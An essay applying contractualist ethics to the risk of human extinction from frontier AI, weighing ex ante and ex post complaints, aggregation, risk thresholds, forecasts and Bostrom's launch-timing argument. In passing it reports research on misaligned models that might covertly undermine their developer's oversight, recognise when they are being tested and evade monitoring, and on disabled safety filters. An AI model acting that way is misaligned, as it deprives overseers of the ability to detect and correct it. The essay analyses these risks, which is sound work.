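| Danger | Each person's complaint ex ante | Worst-off person's complaint ex post | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
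| A 0.5% chance that everyone dies | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40 million |
| A 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a random tenth of humanity | 0.5% | 5% | 40 million |
| An independent 0.5% chance of death for each person | 0.5% | Almost 100% | 40 million |

If the risks are independent, between 39.9 and 40.1 million people would almost certainly die, so the worst-off person is practically certain to die. On the ex ante view, all three dangers are equally objectionable. On the ex post view, the objection to deaths from independent risks is 200 times as strong as the objection to the chance of extinction.

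Frontier AI could create all of these dangers. A misaligned system might kill everyone, a virus made with a model's help might kill some people and spare others, and faulty medical advice would kill patients one at a time. If a system carried the first two dangers in the table, and they could not both happen, each person's ex ante complaint would be 1% and the worst-off person's ex post complaint would be 5.5%. A developer who quoted only the chance of extinction would leave out most of the ex post complaint.

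Steuwer thinks Gas is a problem for the ex post view. Its supporters usually believe that a death is equally bad however many other people die, which suggests that dangers with the same expected number of deaths should be equally hard to justify. But under their own method of discounting, the complaints against Gas are far weaker than those against the wheel. They could make up the difference by adding together forty million tiny complaints, but then it is hard to see why they shouldn't also add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones. They might reply that even a small chance of death is a different kind of complaint from missing some football. Steuwer answers that ex ante contractualists could say the same and then add up the Californians' chances of death under the wheel, which would leave much less reason to adopt the ex post view.

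The agreement between the two views also helps with a misaligned model whose aims are already fixed when a company releases it. In Dust, "the Californian with the predisposition" picks out one person who is certain to die while everyone else is safe. No description picks out a likelier victim of extinction, because the model's aims will doom either everyone or nobody. A company that cannot tell which can only discount everyone's complaint by the chance that the aims are harmless, which gives the same figure as before.

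### What full information would tell us

One argument against the ex ante Pareto principle loses its force when everyone shares the same fate. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, one medicine would leave both children at 0.8. The other would leave one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine gives each child an expected welfare of 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

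Teresa cares more about helping whoever is worse off. If she knew which child would be the unlucky one, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, whether he was Bill or Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now, because she can already work out that she would choose it with full information.

We could use this argument against a technology that is certain to kill some people if we thought its benefits didn't justify their deaths, because with full information we would learn only who would die. But if a system will either be safe or kill everyone, a fully informed developer would release it only if it were safe, so we can't work out in advance what they would decide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. They also note that their main cases are about helping people, not harming them.

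So if building frontier AI gave everyone better prospects than any alternative, this argument would not show that the risk of extinction made building it wrong. Whether it would improve everyone's prospects depends on the benefits.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

If we discount a complaint about extinction so heavily, almost anything else might outweigh it. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates this with a case called Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for an operation for ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of a hundred million people, who face a one-in-a-million chance of all being killed in an AI catastrophe. His donation would halve that chance. The research would save fifty lives in expectation, forty more than the operation.

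Curran asks what Arthur should do if he is sceptical about aggregation, which means adding up many people's complaints so that together they outweigh one person's stronger complaint. He could reject aggregation entirely and compare complaints pairwise. Or he could accept partial aggregation, which allows adding up complaints only if they are strong enough, relative to the competing complaint, to be relevant to it. Either position can be combined with an ex ante or an ex post view, which gives four theories. She argues that Arthur should help the patients under all four.

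In a pairwise comparison, each patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as any citizen's, because Arthur's donation would reduce each citizen's chance of death by one in two million. The figures are the same on the ex post view, because the citizens would all die together.

Partial aggregation would favour the research if the citizens' complaints were relevant to the patients'. Curran uses a test based on work by Alex Voorhoeve to show that they are not. Under this test, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you would be allowed to let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid the smaller one yourself. Her example is Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, he has a very small chance of being killed by a car. Most people think he must cross anyway, so a tiny chance of death is not relevant to a likely death.

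Curran then makes each citizen's risk independent, so we would expect a hundred deaths without the research and fifty with it. Arthur can tell the patients that he expects fifty other people to die if he helps them instead, and an ex post contractualist who accepts partial aggregation should fund the research. Pairwise comparison on the ex post view gives a near tie. Under the ranking rule, for example, the 75th worst-off citizen is over 99% likely to die without the research and very unlikely to die with it, so that citizen's complaint is about as strong as a patient's.

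Arthur can't say anything like this in the original case, because he can be almost certain that no citizen will die as a result of his paying for the operation. "Fifty lives in expectation" is a weighted average of a hundred million deaths and none, and there is no outcome in which fifty people die. Curran thinks such averages matter only when they indicate what is likely to happen, and therefore what we can say to the people we fail to help.

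One objection to Curran is that we should decide whether a complaint is relevant before we discount it. The citizens would then have complaints about death, which are obviously relevant to the patients' complaints about death. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk for the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we judged relevance before discounting the islander's complaint, the passengers' convenience would never count against it, and nobody could open the route.

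Curran mainly argues against longtermism, the view that we should prioritise improving the very long-term future. But she recognises that readers may find fault with the theories instead, since they also seem to rule out sensible spending on natural disasters. She finds it plausible both that we must not let one person die to spare many others an inconvenience and that we may work to prevent catastrophes. She suggests there may be no consistent theory that allows for both.

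### Creating the danger

A developer's position differs from Arthur's in several ways, most obviously in the size of the risk. A system with a 5% chance of killing everyone would give each person a complaint 100,000 times as strong as that of Arthur's citizens.

Curran considers the objection that real catastrophic risks may be much larger than one in a million. She replies that the complaints are weak because a donor can usually reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, not because the risk is small to begin with. She allows that the complaints might deserve extra weight if the risk were already high, because the people facing it would be badly off. This is a good reply for Arthur, but it doesn't help a developer, who is responsible for the whole 5% if nobody else would have built the system.

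At 5%, Curran's test also gives a different answer. If Harry had a one-in-twenty chance of dying on the road, crossing would be heroic, and few people would say he had to do it. The citizens' complaints would therefore pass the test. Curran presents the test only as a necessary condition, so passing it does not prove the complaints are relevant. But she would need another reason to set them aside. If they are relevant, a 5% risk to eight billion people adds up to as many as 400 million complaints about certain death.

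Pairwise comparison weighs individual complaints one at a time, so the size of the population makes no difference. Suppose one patient will die unless a company releases the system. Releasing it would raise her chance of survival from zero to 95% and lower everyone else's by five percentage points. She has the strongest complaint, so pairwise comparison favours exposing all of humanity to a 5% chance of extinction to save her. The ex post view doesn't avoid this result, because everyone would die together. I can't imagine many people accepting it, and it seems a better reason to reject strict pairwise comparison than to release the system. Frick, who would let Gareth die to prevent 20,000 other miners' deaths, would presumably appeal to overall welfare here too.

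Arthur's reassurance that nobody is likely to die also becomes much less convincing. A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say that everyone will probably survive, but so can someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head, since five of the six chambers are empty. "I don't expect this to kill anyone" is a reasonable thing to say to someone you have exposed to a one-in-a-million risk, but it is a weak justification when the risk is one in twenty.

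Another difference is that Arthur did not create the danger. This doesn't affect the calculation at the start, because the government in Gas does create the danger and the two views still agree. But it may affect how much a complaint counts. Curran's test depends on what Harry may refuse to risk for the child. Even if he must accept the small risk of crossing the road, it doesn't follow that a bystander may push him into the road. If harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them, a complaint about a risk a developer creates should count for more than an equal complaint about a risk Arthur leaves in place.

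Finally, the complaints on the other side may be weaker. Arthur must justify his choice to ten people who will die without his money. A developer can point to people who would die during a delay, but if it would lose only profit, people facing a 5% chance of death easily have the stronger complaint.

### One disaster or many accidents

Neither the ex ante view nor the ex post view implies that a chance of extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths, though many people would say it is.

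A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the country held two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, and few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson uses this contrast in *Catastrophic Risk* to ask whether it is worse for 155 people to die at once than for the same number to die in a hundred accidents over four months.

Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion, and Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, gave them a way to study it. Keeney counts one risk as more catastrophic than another if the expected number of deaths is the same but more people could die at once. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. By this definition, the chance of extinction is the most catastrophic of the three dangers in the table. Stefánsson points out that the definition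 needs precise probabilities, which we don't have for AI.

Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risks equally. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with two people, Ann and Bob. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, exactly one person will die. Giving each of them an independent 50% chance of death is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die.

Keeney assumed that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) calls this unrealistic for most catastrophes. In one example, two people face independent risks of 50% and 25%, so there is a 12.5% chance that both will die. If we equalise the risks at 37.5% each, the chance of two deaths could range from zero to 37.5%, depending on how the risks are correlated. We can therefore share a risk more fairly and make it less catastrophic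 at the same time. The paper also proves that, for a given set of individual risks, maximum correlation always gives the most catastrophic distribution of deaths.

Extinction is an extreme case of this. Everyone has an equal chance of dying from it, so nobody can complain that the danger is unfairly distributed, although they can still complain about how the benefits are distributed. Only one of Keeney's two concerns, catastrophe aversion, counts against the risk of extinction.

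It isn't clear that we should be averse to catastrophes in this sense. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* describes a test that asked people to choose between one certain death in a population, without knowing whose, and an independent risk to each person with the same expected number of deaths. Most chose the certain death, which is the choice catastrophe aversion favours. Later research has found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In any case, the independent risks in this test would very rarely kill more than five people, so we can learn little about extinction from the answers.

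In work that Steuwer discusses, Victor Tadros argues for the opposite preference. He would reject an option that is certain to kill exactly one person in favor of one with a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. He thinks we have a special reason to avoid definite harm, and that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, because no single person suffers both. Extended to AI, his argument would make a small chance of extinction easier to justify than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

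Steuwer objects that Tadros's view implies we have less reason to prevent the second death than the first. Each death is just as bad for the person who dies, whether or not someone else dies too. I think Steuwer is right, but his objection supports treating the two options equally. It doesn't give us a reason to be especially averse to catastrophes.

Contractualists could object more strongly to a catastrophe than to separate deaths because of what the catastrophe does to each person. Stefánsson supposes that Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. Losing both would be a disaster for their patients, who could complain on their own behalf. Extinction would leave no patients behind, but it would take away hopes that someone who dies in an accident can usually keep, such as that her children will outlive her and that others will continue her work. If these hopes are part of what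 makes her life go well, she has a stronger complaint about extinction than about an accident that kills only her.

This probably makes some difference, but not enough to close the gap in the table. On the ex post view, extinction would have to be 200 times as bad for each person as dying alone for the 0.5% chance of it to be as hard to justify as the scattered deaths. Any special badness of extinction must therefore come mostly from something other than the complaints of people now alive.

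### No one left to complain

The victims of extinction would have a complaint even though nobody would be alive afterwards to make it. Murder victims can't complain either, and we don't think that excuses their murderers. If a complaint disappeared when nobody was left to express it, a developer that had killed all but one of us could improve its moral position by killing the last survivor.

Steuwer points out that justifying an act to each person means considering even complaints that nobody will ever raise. And eight billion people could raise this complaint before the company decides.

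Ex post contractualists consider, before choosing, the complaints people would have in each possible outcome. The name "ex post" can suggest instead that complaints arise only after the harm. Richard Y Chappell made a similar point in the comments on *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, an online guide to an earlier version of Curran's paper. He asked why a harm that never happens should give anyone an ex post complaint. The reply was that ex post contractualists want a theory that can guide decisions, and waiting to see what happens doesn't help with that.

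One practical difference is that extinction would leave nobody to demand an explanation, punish the people responsible or change the rules, as survivors could after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. A developer therefore has to be able to justify the risk of extinction before taking it.

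## Can a risk be too small for anyone to object to?

Nobody has measured the chance that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe, and estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because people are estimating different things. One person may be estimating the chance of extinction within ten years, and another the chance of a permanent loss of control at any time.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% because some people gave very high figures. Wording also made a difference. With no time limit, the median was again 5%, but it was 10% in a group asked only about disasters caused by a human failure to control AI.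 Those two medians can't both be correct, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute spent months getting AI experts to debate with superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. By the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity. They made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and they expected slower progress than we have had. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters' underestimate of AI progress is a reason not to rely on the lowest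 risk figures, although people can underestimate what AI will be able to do without underestimating how dangerous it will be.

Some developers themselves give higher figures. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, puts the risk above 10% within a decade. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave no date, and the phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction.

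Regulators in other industries set limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees dangerous workplaces, explains its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a member of the public's risk of death as intolerable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between those limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

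| Estimate | Probability | Average per year | Compared with the HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | About 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| AI researchers, extinction or severe loss of power within 100 years | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| Hubinger, within a decade | Above 10% | Above 1 in 100 | Over 100 times |

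The annual figures spread each risk evenly over its period. If most of the danger falls in a few years, the risk in those years is much higher. The researchers' figure also includes outcomes that people might survive, so it overstates the risk of death. Even so, only the superforecasters' estimate is below the HSE's limit for the public, and it is about fifty times the level that the HSE regards as broadly acceptable. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year from all causes, so an added risk of 1% a year would more than double the average person's chance of dying in a given year.

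A developer could fairly reply that the HSE's limits are conventions, based partly on the risks people already tolerated and chosen with factories and power stations in mind. But it is hard to see why a limit for AI should be looser. The HSE also has a guideline that an accident killing fifty or more people at once should have a chance of no more than one in 5,000 a year. Three of the four estimates in the table, which concern the fate of eight billion people, exceed that.

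### What a "low" risk is

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

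"Low" is hard to compare with the HSE's limits. A yearly risk of one in a thousand is low in the sense that the harm probably won't happen, but it is ten times what the HSE would tolerate.

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August rating and only partly agreed with it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the methods behind the rating would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left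 out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

Two organisations agree that the risk was low, but the reason METR gives, that the models had limited capabilities, will not last. Those limits are not a safety measure, and they provide less reassurance each time Anthropic succeeds in making its models more capable.

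A low risk may rise quickly if AI speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risks of automating AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

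### Harry and the road

Suppose that a particular release really does carry a tiny risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Should that count at all?

One argument for ignoring a tiny risk starts from the ex ante view. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, which is about where donors should give, treats a tiny chance of a grave harm like a tiny harm. If you could either save a woman called Nora from dying or save any number of people from a papercut each, the papercuts would be irrelevant. If tiny chances of death are like papercuts, they are also irrelevant when weighed against Nora's death.

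Curran uses Alex Voorhoeve's explanation of why papercuts don't count to develop the relevance test. We are permitted to care more about our own lives than about strangers' lives, so nobody has to die to save someone else, even if the result would be better overall. But it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. When you and the stranger both need a third person's help, pressing your own claim could deprive her of it. If you would have had to put up with the sore throat to save her yourself, you can't ask the third person to treat it instead of saving her. Harry must accept a very small risk of being run over to save a choking child, so by the same reasoning he can't ask a rescuer to spare him such a risk instead of saving the child.

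The test compares two complaints, though, and the answer depends on both. If the child is well and has only dropped her sweet, Harry may stay on his side of the road, because the same very small risk of being run over is now a good enough reason. Voorhoeve's argument can therefore show only that a risk is too small to set against something far more serious, not that it is too small for anyone to object to. A company that will save dying patients by releasing a model this month may be able to use the argument, but one that wants to beat a competitor to market can't.

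The test also doesn't give a precise threshold. Most people would probably still expect Harry to cross if his chance of being killed were one in 10,000, the HSE's annual limit. At one in a hundred, roughly Hubinger's estimate for a single year, many would excuse him. Even so, the test makes it hard to dismiss the higher estimates of AI risk as too small to matter.

Some of Curran's critics think the road itself affects our judgement. They suggest we might judge differently if the only way to save the child were to enter a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran isn't sure she agrees, and she gives more weight to people's judgements about everyday situations than to their judgements about very abstract ones.

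If the chances are the same, something else must explain our different reactions. On the road, Harry can look, listen and run. He has also used roads all his life and accepts some danger in exchange for using them. In a lottery he can do nothing to protect himself. Most people exposed to AI risk are closer to Harry in the lottery, since they can't protect themselves when a company trains its next model. So even if Curran is right to trust everyday judgements about everyday risks, those judgements may not apply to AI.

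### Ten thousand small steps

Harry crosses the road once, but an AI company keeps making decisions about what to train, what to release and which safeguards to use. Suppose it makes 10,000 of these decisions over ten years, and each adds an independent one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. A healthy patient has roughly the same chance of dying from a general anaesthetic, and few people would refuse an operation because of it. But the chance of surviving all 10,000 decisions is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%.

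If we may ignore a chance of one in 100,000, we may ignore each of these decisions, and the company has created a 9.5% chance of extinction without doing anything anyone could object to.

Something similar could happen with periodic risk reports. Imagine that Anthropic publishes two a year for ten years, and each correctly finds that the risk is low, at one in 200. After twenty reports, the total risk is again about 9.5%, close to the figure that Hubinger thinks the risk exceeds. He could therefore agree with every report and still be right about the total risk over the decade.

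In a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit wrote that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but we shouldn't when it would affect a very large number of people or when we will take it a very large number of times. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail on a given day if there are many such components and they run every day. Parfit also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself.

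Contractualists who oppose aggregation can't easily accept Parfit's point about large numbers of people, because it involves adding up different people's complaints. But they can accept his point about repetition. The 10,000 decisions all endanger the same people, so we can reach 9.5% by adding up the risks to one person, which Scanlon allows. The usual objection to aggregation, that nobody experiences the total, doesn't apply here because each person faces the full 9.5% risk.

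The comparison with papercuts also fails here, because 10,000 small chances of death add up to a large chance of death, while 10,000 papercuts add up only to a lot of pain.

It also explains why Frick's argument about vaccines does not help the company. In his example, each extra dose did not change the other children's chances, but each extra decision by an AI company makes everyone's chances slightly worse, so we can't approve the whole series of decisions merely because we would approve each one.

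In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Joe Horton argues that small risks are a problem for partial aggregation, the view that we should add up only relevant complaints, even when the risks fall on different people. In outline, his argument is that many people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a migraine, so it seems right to save one person from a migraine instead of saving another from a one-in-a-million chance of death. If you make that choice a million times, for different people, you should expect to prevent a million migraines and let one person die. But if you had faced a single choice between preventing a million migraines and saving one life, a partial aggregationist would have told you to save the life. Horton concludes that we should add up everyone's complaints.

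On his view, none of the company's decisions was negligible, because a one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

A partial aggregationist could reply that we should judge the series of choices as a whole and reject it. That seems sensible, but we would then have to decide where a series begins and ends.

### Which risk does a company have to justify?

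A single training run is too small a unit for judging whether people can object to the risk, because the company can choose how finely to divide its work. It could halve the risk of each decision by splitting the same work into twice as many decisions, and so pass a moral test applied to each one without reducing the total risk.

Everything humanity does is too large a unit for judging whether someone's risk to others is justified. Over a lifetime, the risks from cars, medicines, power stations and other people's cooking add up to something serious, but no driver has to justify all of them.

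Scanlon's theory suggests an answer in between, because it assesses principles rather than single acts. If a principle permits a company to take any step that adds a risk below one in 100,000, the relevant risk is the total from all the steps the principle would allow. A company cannot be responsible for everything its competitors do, but it can at least be responsible for its own programme, because it planned that programme, expects to continue it and could stop.

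The benefits have to cover the same period as the risk. If each of 10,000 decisions is worth a one-in-100,000 risk to each person it endangers, then all of them together may be worth a risk of roughly 9.5%. It is a mistake to weigh the benefits of the whole programme against the risk of only the next step.

Aircraft engineers divide risk in a better way, by starting from the total. US aviation authorities wanted no more than about one catastrophic accident caused by a systems failure in every ten million hours of flight. They assumed that an airliner might have around a hundred ways of failing catastrophically, so they allowed each a chance of one in a billion per hour. A manufacturer that finds another hundred possible catastrophic failures can't allow each of them one in a billion as well, because that would double the total. An AI developer that assesses each model separately, with no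 limit on the total, has no rule for when to stop adding risk.

An incident at Anthropic shows how much depends on the choice of unit. The company uses filters that should block any help with making a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Any one of those conversations was almost certainly harmless. But what Anthropic has to justify is leaving all of them unfiltered for nearly a year. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation would have added up to about 12%. (The real figure is presumably far lower, since contractors are doing paid work and few of them want to make a weapon.)

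The company might also argue that past risks are over. If everyone is still alive after 5,000 of its decisions, the rest of the plan carries a risk of only about 4.9%, and nobody can die from a danger that has already passed. That is true, and it's a good reason to judge a plan by the risk that remains. But a company that has no plan and only ever considers one more step will conclude at every point that almost no risk remains.

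### Odds that nobody knows

The examples so far have had precise probabilities. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

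Anthropic's rating depends on a judgement of this kind. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the company's oversight. If that is true, the lack of any observed severe and pervasive misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but if it is false, the evidence is much weaker. The report lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and may realise more often than it thinks when they are being tested.

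A developer might say that people's complaints are weaker when the risk is speculative. On this view, people who object to a risk should be able to show that it exists, and a guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet is very weak evidence.

But someone who doesn't know which estimate to believe still has to make a decision, and people usually do this by averaging the estimates, weighted by how credible each one is. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. If you think each group is equally likely to be right, your estimate should be about 10%. If you think the worried group has only a 5% chance of being right, your estimate should still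 be about 1.1%, which is nine times the sceptics' figure. Nobody has strong enough evidence to be almost certain that the worried group is wrong, as you would have to be to arrive at the sceptics' figure.

This method is open to abuse, because anyone could invent a very high probability of disaster and demand that we include it in the average. We can reasonably give almost no weight to a stranger who says a new toaster has a 20% chance of ending the world. It is much harder to dismiss researchers who study the danger for a living, particularly when they work for the company creating it.

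Averaging means that uncertainty does not weaken a complaint, but uncertainty might strengthen one. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people tend to dislike unknown odds. Suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. Most prefer an urn that they know contains 50 red and 50 black balls to one that contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, even though they would be equally happy to bet on red or black with either urn. If that preference is reasonable, a risk of death of unknown size is worse than a known risk equal to its average. Many decision theorists think the preference is a mistake, because someone with no information about the second urn has no reason to expect fewer red balls than black.

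Even if an aversion to unknown odds is reasonable, it doesn't only favour caution. Nobody knows how many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, either. Someone with this aversion has to compare the uncertainty of building AI with that of not building it, and it isn't obvious that building it is always the more uncertain choice.

Scanlon points out that people want justified confidence in their safety, and this gives them a better reason to object. An airline passenger can have that confidence without understanding the engines, because other people have tested them and recorded how often they fail. If experts can't say whether the risk from frontier AI is 0.12% or 20%, nobody can have that confidence. Lacking it is a loss even if the true risk turns out to be tiny, so discounting the complaint by the probability of death would leave part of it out.

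This part of the complaint is stronger if the developer could reduce the uncertainty. Some of it is unavoidable, but some comes from what companies choose to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to a great deal of private information, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger, but the redactions leave people unable to check a judgement on which their lives may depend. Publishing everything would not have removed the uncertainty, though, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers had seen the evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

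In other industries, the burden of proof often falls on whoever creates the danger. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of taking too few precautions has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, a developer that could not show its risk was small would have to justify imposing a risk that might be large.

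## Could the benefits justify the risk to each person?

Even a large risk can be worth taking if the benefits are large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about extinction from AI, makes the strongest case that they are. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that people now alive could expect to live longer if someone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, reasonably soon. He thinks this holds even if building it carries a high risk of killing them all.

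Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Everyone alive is in a similar position, since ageing will kill us if nothing else does first. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to save most of them.

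### Where the 97% comes from

The average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it did what we wanted, would find ways to reverse ageing. Everyone would then have the same risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average.

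Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Each person's life expectancy is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 years if nobody ever launches it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is this high because 1,400 years is such a long time. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still above the 25% chance Amodei gave of things going very badly. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

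In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, so his calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether AI systems have interests of their own. He draws no conclusion about policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to delay it could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military projects or by turning into a permanent ban. When a commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom answered that it shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable.

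### Never, or a year from now?

The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching, but few people who want to slow AI down are asking for it never to be launched. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to want superintelligence eventually. The more realistic alternative is to build it later, when it is safer, and anyone who survives the wait can still have the 1,400 years.

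A simplified calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, so each person has a 90% chance of surviving. If we wait a year, each person has to survive both the year and the launch. Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year, so the chance of surviving both is 0.975 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the launch risk after another year of safety work. Waiting improves each person's chance of survival if *p* is below about 7.7%.

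However, a 1-in-40 annual risk of death is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom uses it because people who faced that risk every year would live another 40 years on average. But most people die when they are old, so far fewer than 1 in 40 die in any one year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.3%.

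| Risk of launching today | Risk below which a year's wait pays, if 1 in 40 people dies each year | The same, if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Waiting cannot pay | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 49.6% |

The table ignores the year of ordinary life people would have while they waited, which makes almost no difference next to 1,400 years. When the risk is high, waiting a year is worthwhile even if safety researchers remove only a small fraction of the risk in that time, but they would have to remove about three quarters of it if the risk is only 1%.

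By this test, a 10% risk is easily justified if the alternative is never building superintelligence, but not if another year of work would make the launch even slightly safer. A developer who cites the size of the benefits is therefore responding only to people who oppose ever building it.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom considers delay too. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and he finds the wait that gives people the longest life expectancy. The answer is

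*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. In effect, we should wait until another year of safety work would save fewer lives, on average, than ageing and disease would take during it.

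He then adds complications, including discounting and risk aversion. Discounting gives less weight to years further in the future, in this case 3% less for each year. Risk aversion here means that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already has centuries to live. The table gives some of his results. Each column after the third also includes the changes made in the column before it.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Counting years of life only | With 3% discounting | If life afterwards is twice as good | With risk aversion |
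|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
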